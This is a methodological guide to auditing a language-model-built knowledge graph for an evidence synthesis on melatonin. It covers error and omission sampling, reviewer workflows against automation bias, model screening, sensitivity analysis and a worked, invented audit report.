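When the synthesis relies on chains of links, the team should also sample chains. The error rate for single links gives only a broad range for chains, and it doesn't cover cases where every link is right but the links don't fit together. Reviewers could sample 50 of the chains the synthesis uses and judge whether each supports its conclusion. If ten fail, the failure rate is 20 percent, with an interval of about 11 to 33 percent. This interval is too narrow if many chains share a link, because one mistake can then make several fail, so reviewers should also report how many different links caused the failures.

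The same methods work for other parts of the graph. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) applies sampling by group to the step that matches names in a text to entries in a database. The melatonin team could use this sampling to estimate how often the software confused the tablet with the hormone.

### Estimating what the graph leaves out

To estimate how many findings are missing from the graph, the team could pick ten of the 150 papers at random and have two people list by hand every finding the graph should contain. They need written rules about what counts as a finding, or they will disagree over whether a result in a footnote belongs on the list. They should also finish their lists before they see the graph, because seeing it first would influence what they look for.

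Suppose the ten papers contain 120 findings and 24 of them are missing from the graph, so the estimated omission rate is 20 percent. If the findings were independent, the Wilson interval would run from about 14 to 28 percent. But omissions also cluster by paper, for instance when the software fails to read a table. With 12 findings per paper and ρ at 0.1, the design effect is 2.1, and the interval widens to about 12 to 32 percent. Checking six findings in each of 20 papers would give a more precise estimate than checking 12 in each of ten, though opening the extra papers would take longer.

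The team should also compare omission rates for different kinds of findings. In an invented example, the graph lacks 10 of 90 positive findings (11 percent) and 14 of 30 null results (47 percent). The overall rate of 20 percent would not show that the graph makes melatonin look more effective than the papers do. Thirty null results is a small sample, but a gap this large would justify searching all 150 papers for missing null results.

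This method can't detect papers that the team never found. To estimate how many there are, someone who hasn't seen the original list can run a new search, and the team can apply the two-reviewer formula to the two sets of results. Suppose the new search finds 90 relevant papers, 75 of which are among the original 150. The estimated total is 150 × 90 ÷ 75, or 180 papers, so the graph would be missing about 30. This estimate is probably low too, since both searches are likely to miss unpublished trials.

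### When the human answers are wrong

These estimates all compare the graph with someone's judgement of what the papers say, and that judgement can be wrong. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026), ten experts checked Wikidata facts that the researchers had already filtered by popularity and format, and their check still removed 19 percent of the remaining subjects.

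Trained people also disagree about whether someone has found an error. In the study by Xi and colleagues, pairs of graduate-level researchers judged whether language models had correctly identified the planted errors. They disagreed in 32 of 285 cases, or 11 percent, even though they knew what each error was.

Mistakes in the reference answers matter most when the graph is very accurate. Suppose 2 percent of links are wrong, and the expert who gives the final verdict catches them all but also rejects 1 percent of the correct ones. The measured error rate will be about 3 percent, and about a third of the links counted as errors will be correct.

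Using several experts helps but is expensive. Marchesin and Silvello say that three to five people usually judge each link. At the $5.71 per link per expert that Marchesin and colleagues assume, having three experts check 200 links would cost about $3,400. A cheaper plan is to have one person check every link and a second person check all the rejected links and a random sample of the accepted ones. The sample is essential because rechecking only the rejected links can reveal false rejections but not errors that the first person accepted.

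The hand-made lists of findings also need checking. After comparing them with the graph, the two people should look up any finding that is in the graph but missing from their lists. If nine of these are correct, the total rises from 120 findings to 129, of which the graph has 105, and the omission rate falls from 20 to about 19 percent. The change is small here, but without this step the team would wrongly count nine findings missing from its lists as errors in the graph.

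## How to organise a review so that people keep checking

A sampling plan sets how many links to check, but reviewers still have to look carefully after forty good links in a row. The order of the work can help. Reviewers can read some papers before they open the graph, write a verdict on each passage before they see the link, and settle disagreements by reading the whole paper. They can then test whether the conclusions hold without the weakest evidence, and report what they did. Most of the evidence for these steps comes from other tasks, such as writing with an AI or transcribing old documents.

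### How researchers check when they decide for themselves

Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, observed 16 academic researchers. Each spent half an hour thinking aloud while using a language model, usually ChatGPT, on a task from their own research. The observers did not say beforehand that they were interested in checking.

Six of the 16 put off checking until they needed the information for a paper, a thesis or a dataset. This saves effort on ideas that are later dropped, but Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that the later check may never happen. A reviewer of the melatonin synthesis has no later stage at which to check, because the information gets used in the synthesis itself.

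When people asked for a summary of a paper they knew, they checked parts of the summary, often because something clashed with what they remembered. They often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers without checking, even though they were least likely to notice errors in those by themselves.

One participant, who had received inaccurate quotations from the model before, looked one up and found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph. The participant decided that the quotation was correct and did not check the next two. Strictly speaking, the quotation was wrong because the model had joined two sentences into one, so the participant regained trust in the model after missing an error.

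Six people noticed inaccuracies and accepted them without checking further. One saw that the model had written GPT-4 where the paper had GPT-4V, a version that can also process images, and decided it "kind of doesn't matter". That may have been right for the task, but a reviewer who accepts an error without noting it leaves colleagues with no record of it.

The study can't supply a detection rate because it was small, the researchers planted no errors, and they could observe only the decisions that people voiced. But it suggests that a review shouldn't depend on each reviewer's sense of when to check. The team can select the links in advance and require a verdict on every one, even if the first fifty are correct.

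### Read some papers before opening the graph

It is better for the team to choose which papers to read from the list of 150 than from the graph. Reviewers who use the graph to find the important papers will never pick one whose findings the model failed to extract. The team can read the same ten random papers in which two people list findings by hand to estimate omissions. At an hour per paper for each person, this takes 20 hours, but the omission estimate needs most of that time anyway.

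The evidence for reading first is indirect. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) cites two relevant studies. In an experiment by Zhi and colleagues, people who began a task without free access to a language model thought more critically, remembered more of the material and produced better work when they had enough time. In the other study, students who came up with their own ideas before consulting a model gained nothing immediately but did best on a later task without the model.

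Neither result is about catching errors, and the first held only when people had enough time, so a reviewer with two days to finish may not benefit. In the memory experiments with word lists, people remembered more when they expected to manage without their notes, which is another reason to try it. The two readers should therefore know from the start that they will have to list the findings without the graph.

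### Write a verdict before seeing the link

For each link in the sample, the program can first show the reviewer only the passage. The reviewer records what the passage reports about the effect of melatonin on alertness, for example, by choosing "increases", "decreases", "no change" or "doesn't say", and adds any condition such as a dose or an age limit. The program then shows the link. It keeps the first answer even if the reviewer changes it, so the team can later see how often reviewers changed their answers after seeing the link.

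*Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Schroeder and colleagues of people who labelled texts with help from a language model. Seeing the model's labels made people more confident but no faster, and they tended to defer to the model. If seeing the model's answer saves no time, hiding it for a minute shouldn't slow people down much. But the study tested subjective labelling, where people may be more willing to defer than they would be about a trial result.

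Writing an answer might double the time per passage, from 30 seconds to a minute. For 200 links, that adds less than two hours.

Because the model chose the passage, the reviewer will still need to check some links against the whole paper. The reviewer should also open the paper whenever the first answer differs from the link.

### Questions that make people stop and think

A team could instead show people the AI's output and ask them a question about it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people, who judged AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans had a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to work out what the AI had assumed in at least one step of its plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

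People who looked for assumptions missed errors least often, and those who answered the what-if question missed them most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically reliable, but neither differed reliably from the control group. Answering both questions brought no reliable benefit either, although people rated it the most helpful. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the question about assumptions, but they found no clear evidence that a team would miss fewer errors by asking it than by asking no question at all.

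Their adjusted results contradict their raw scores. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, the order of the groups reverses, and the people who looked for assumptions appear the least accurate. People also do better on plans with errors in the adjusted results, but worse in the raw scores. Swapped codes for right and wrong answers would explain both reversals. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the adjusted figures can't be used as evidence for the question about assumptions.

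Ghosh and colleagues cite an older, more favourable experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021). People relied less on wrong AI suggestions when they had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong than when they were given ordinary AI explanations, but they often found the most effective versions of this approach frustrating.

The main experiment by Kewenig and colleagues also shows this burden. They had 297 people write two short professional briefs with an AI. Before the AI drafted the first brief, about half had to specify their message, reader and aim, and then choose how to break down the task. The researchers call this a metacognitive scaffold, meaning support for planning and monitoring one's own thinking.

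The scaffold raised the briefs' scores from a language model grader by 0.09 points on a four-point scale, and human graders of a smaller set also preferred the briefs written with it. A small advantage remained in the second brief, which everyone wrote without the scaffold. But people who used the scaffold spent 28 minutes on the first brief, compared with 16 for those who didn't. They also reported a heavier mental load, felt less in control and rated the AI as less helpful.

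Some people took shortcuts even though there was a bonus for the best work. In the second task, 119 of the 297 participants pasted large parts of the instructions into their prompts, including 56 of the 153 who had just used the scaffold. The experiment measured writing quality, so it is evidence that planning helps people direct an AI, but not that it helps them catch the AI's mistakes.

Asking reviewers a few questions where the synthesis draws its conclusions is more promising than asking one after every link. With 200 links, that would add hours of work for an uncertain benefit, and reviewers might soon click through the questions. Before accepting that melatonin makes shift work safer, a reviewer could write down what the claim assumes, such as that the nurses became more alert and that more alert nurses have fewer accidents. Each assumption then needs its own evidence.

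### Dividing the work between people and models

People can do the extraction themselves and use a model only as a check. Manso, Fu and Thompson (2026), in *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier*, did this for a dataset of 2,507 comparisons between scientific methods, drawn from 268 papers. After people extracted every comparison, GPT-4 searched each paper for the supporting evidence, compared the numbers with the recorded entries and marked whether they matched. A person settled any mismatch.

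To avoid automation bias, Manso and colleagues had people commit to an answer before seeing the model's. This removes one obvious cause of the bias, but people could still defer to the model when settling disagreements. In describing the procedure, Manso and colleagues give their reasons for this order but don't measure its effect.

The drawback is that people have to do all the reading. At an hour per paper, extracting the melatonin findings by hand would take 150 hours, longer than it would take to open the paper behind each of the 2,000 links. But a team would have time to do this for the nine trials behind the claim about sleep.

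Yi's Double Triangle Annotation requires much less human work. Two language models transcribe the same document, and the program accepts any answer they agree on. When they differ, a person compares both answers with the original page and decides. A second pair of models and a second person repeat the process, and a final reviewer settles any differences between the two results.

Yi measured the accuracy of this method on one page of a French medical directory from 1887, with about 380 fields such as names and addresses. The four models got 4.4 to 14.1 percent of words wrong. After a person settled each pair's conflicts, the error rate fell to 3.0 percent for one pair and 0.8 percent for the other. After the final review it was 0.3 percent. The two people corrected 70 and 100 fields, and the final reviewer corrected 16.

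Yi argues that people are less likely to defer to a model if they see two conflicting answers instead of one suggestion. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't compare the two approaches.

The method fails when both models make the same mistake. In the directory, a hyphen split the name Taibout at the end of a line and looked like a faded letter. Both models in one pair read "Taitbout", so the program accepted it. The models in the other pair gave different readings, and the person who chose between them also picked "Taitbout". The two pairs' results then matched, so the final reviewer never saw the name.

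Yi then applied the method to a larger set of 13,595 fields, and the models in each pair agreed on more than 85 percent. People checked 60 of the agreed fields and found no errors. By the rule of three, up to 5 percent of the agreed fields could still be wrong.

Models may all misread a melatonin trial in the same plausible way, as with that hyphen, because the same wording can mislead every one of them. Comparing two whole graphs would also leave a person to review nearly every link, since Xie and colleagues found that graphs from different models had very few links in common. It would be more practical to have two models judge the same link against the same passage, with people resolving the conflicts and checking a random sample of the agreements.

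The remaining option is to let a model screen the links and give people the doubtful ones. Studies of screening usually report three measures:

precision = correct links accepted ÷ all links accepted

recall = correct links accepted ÷ all correct links

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Someone who rejects 10 percent of the correct links has a recall of 90 percent. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. When researchers calculate recall from a list of extracted links, they leave out findings the software never extracted.

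Tsaneva and colleagues compared nine ways of validating a computer science knowledge graph on 3,600 of its links. The original software, which already included some automatic checks, had 75 percent precision. Adding a language model raised precision to 87 percent but lowered F1 by 5 percent. When people judged only the links on which the automatic methods disagreed, precision was 80 percent, and F1 rose by 5 percent to 82 percent.

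If those changes in F1 are percentage points, the formula gives a recall of roughly 79 percent for the original software, 61 percent with the language model and 84 percent with people. The language model made the graph cleaner but lost about a fifth of the correct links. In a medical graph, those might include the null results.

Screening can do even more harm in a graph that is already accurate. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 melatonin links are wrong, and a model rejects 80 of them along with 380 of the 1,900 correct ones. If the team deletes every rejected link, precision rises from 95 to 98.7 percent, but recall falls from 100 to 80 percent and F1 from 97.4 to 88.4 percent.

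Checking the 460 rejected links instead, at three minutes each, would take 23 hours and let people restore the 380 correct ones. The 20 wrong links that the model accepted would remain, though people might find some of them by checking a random sample of accepted links.

How well a model screens links depends on the evidence it has. In *Evidence Grounding vs. Memorization*, Upadhyay, Erickson and McGuinness (2026) gave two small, since superseded language models 300 claims to judge against DBpedia, a graph based on Wikipedia. Working from memory alone, the models were right 72 and 75 percent of the time. Both were right 84 percent of the time when they could also see the graph's links for the things in each claim.

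Upadhyay and colleagues tested claims against a graph they treated as correct. A melatonin reviewer has to test the graph itself, so the screening model needs access to the papers.

The type of model matters too, especially for null results. Upadhyay and colleagues also tested graph neural networks, which pass information between connected nodes. On claims that something was not the case, these networks were right about half the time, no better than guessing. BERT, an older language model they trained on the same kind of claims, was right 92 percent of the time when it received the links as text.

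For the melatonin graph, a sensible division of work is for people to extract the findings from the nine sleep trials and judge the passages behind the other important links. A model can screen the rest, provided that it deletes nothing and that people check what it rejects and a random sample of what it accepts.

### Remove the weakest evidence and restore what is missing

After checking the links, the team should test whether its conclusions depend on the doubtful ones. It decides what counts as weak evidence, removes that evidence and sees whether the conclusions still hold. Systematic reviewers call this a sensitivity analysis. The team should write down its rule for what counts as weak before it sees how removing the evidence affects the conclusions, because otherwise it will be tempted to keep the evidence it likes.

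The right unit to remove is usually a whole trial rather than a single link. Suppose that eight of the nine melatonin trials found longer sleep and one found no difference. The team reads the trials in full and finds that three of the eight lost more than a third of their participants. Without those three, five of the remaining six still found longer sleep, so the conclusion holds. If the team had removed three links instead, 57 others would still have supported the claim, so nothing would have changed.

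Counting trials is crude because it gives a trial with 32 nurses the same weight as one with 400. If the trials measured sleep in similar ways, a statistician can calculate the average effect with and without the weak trials.

Removing evidence from the graph can't show how missing evidence would affect a claim. The melatonin graph contains all three trials that found better alertness but only two of the seven that found no change. Once the team adds the other five, it should drop the claim.

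The claim about safety depends on a single link from alertness to accidents, which comes from a study of lorry drivers. Without that link, nothing in the graph connects melatonin to safety. Whenever a conclusion depends on one link, somebody should read the paper behind it in full.

When a team has an AI rewrite the synthesis from the reduced graph, the wording may change from one run to the next even if the evidence doesn't. The team therefore also needs to produce two versions from the full graph first, to see how much variation to expect.

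### What the official guidance asks authors to report

Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence issued a joint position on AI in evidence synthesis in 2025. According to SEI's *Position statement on AI use in evidence synthesis* (2025), the people who write a synthesis remain responsible for it, including the decision to use AI. Cochrane also expects them to report their use of AI openly and to make sure it doesn't weaken their methods.

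The University of British Columbia's UBC Wiki lists more specific requirements. Authors may use AI if they can demonstrate that it doesn't compromise the rigour or integrity of the synthesis, and people should oversee it. Authors should also fully report any use of AI that "makes or suggests judgements".

That phrase covers the melatonin graph, because every link is a model's interpretation of a passage. The team therefore has to report both how it built the graph and any AI it used to write the text.

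The four organisations support a longer set of recommendations called RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), which also applies to developers of AI tools. RAISE first appeared in September 2024 and was expanded to three papers in the summer of 2025, according to slides from the National Academies. *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a guide from the review software company Nested Knowledge, refers to a version from April 2026. Review authors should therefore state which version they followed.

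The joint statement's key messages set out duties without giving numerical targets, so a team that wants to show that its methods are still rigorous has to decide for itself how many links to check and how to measure what its reviewers miss.

### A completed report for the melatonin graph

Both the graph and the report below are invented. The team checked all 100 links behind the main conclusions and 100 of the other 1,900, with 50 planted errors mixed in. The estimate for the whole graph weights each group by its share of the links and allows for errors that the reviewers missed. The review took about 50 hours, half as long as it would have taken to open the paper behind every link.

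| Item | What the team reports |
|---|---|
| Graph | 2,000 links from 150 papers. An appendix gives the language model, its version, the date and the full instructions |
| Guidance followed | RAISE, April 2026 version |
| Read before opening the graph | Ten papers chosen at random, in which two people listed the findings by hand |
| Links checked | 200. The reviewer wrote a verdict on each passage before seeing the link |
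| Sources opened | The passages behind all 200 links, and 41 papers in full. The team searched the other 109 papers only for results on alertness |
| Errors confirmed | 20 of the 30 links that the reviewer marked as wrong: 15 among the 100 important links and 5 among the others. The full papers supported the other ten, which the team restored |
| Detection rate | 80 percent (40 of 50 planted errors; 95% interval 67 to 89 percent). The team has removed all the planted errors |
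| Estimated errors before correction | About 140 links, or 7 percent of the graph (roughly 3.5 to 14 percent, not counting uncertainty in the detection rate). About four errors probably remain among the important links |
| Omissions found | 24 of 129 findings in the ten papers (19 percent), including 14 null results. The search for results on alertness found five missing trials, all with no change. A new literature search found 15 relevant papers that were not in the graph |
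| AI used in the review | A second language model checked the data that people had extracted from the nine sleep trials. A person settled every disagreement |
| Effect on the conclusions | "Melatonin lengthens sleep" stands without the three weakest trials. The team has withdrawn the claims about alertness and safety |
| Not checked | 1,800 links; the quality of any trial except the nine on sleep; whether the software merged or split names correctly; the findings of the 15 new papers; unpublished trials |
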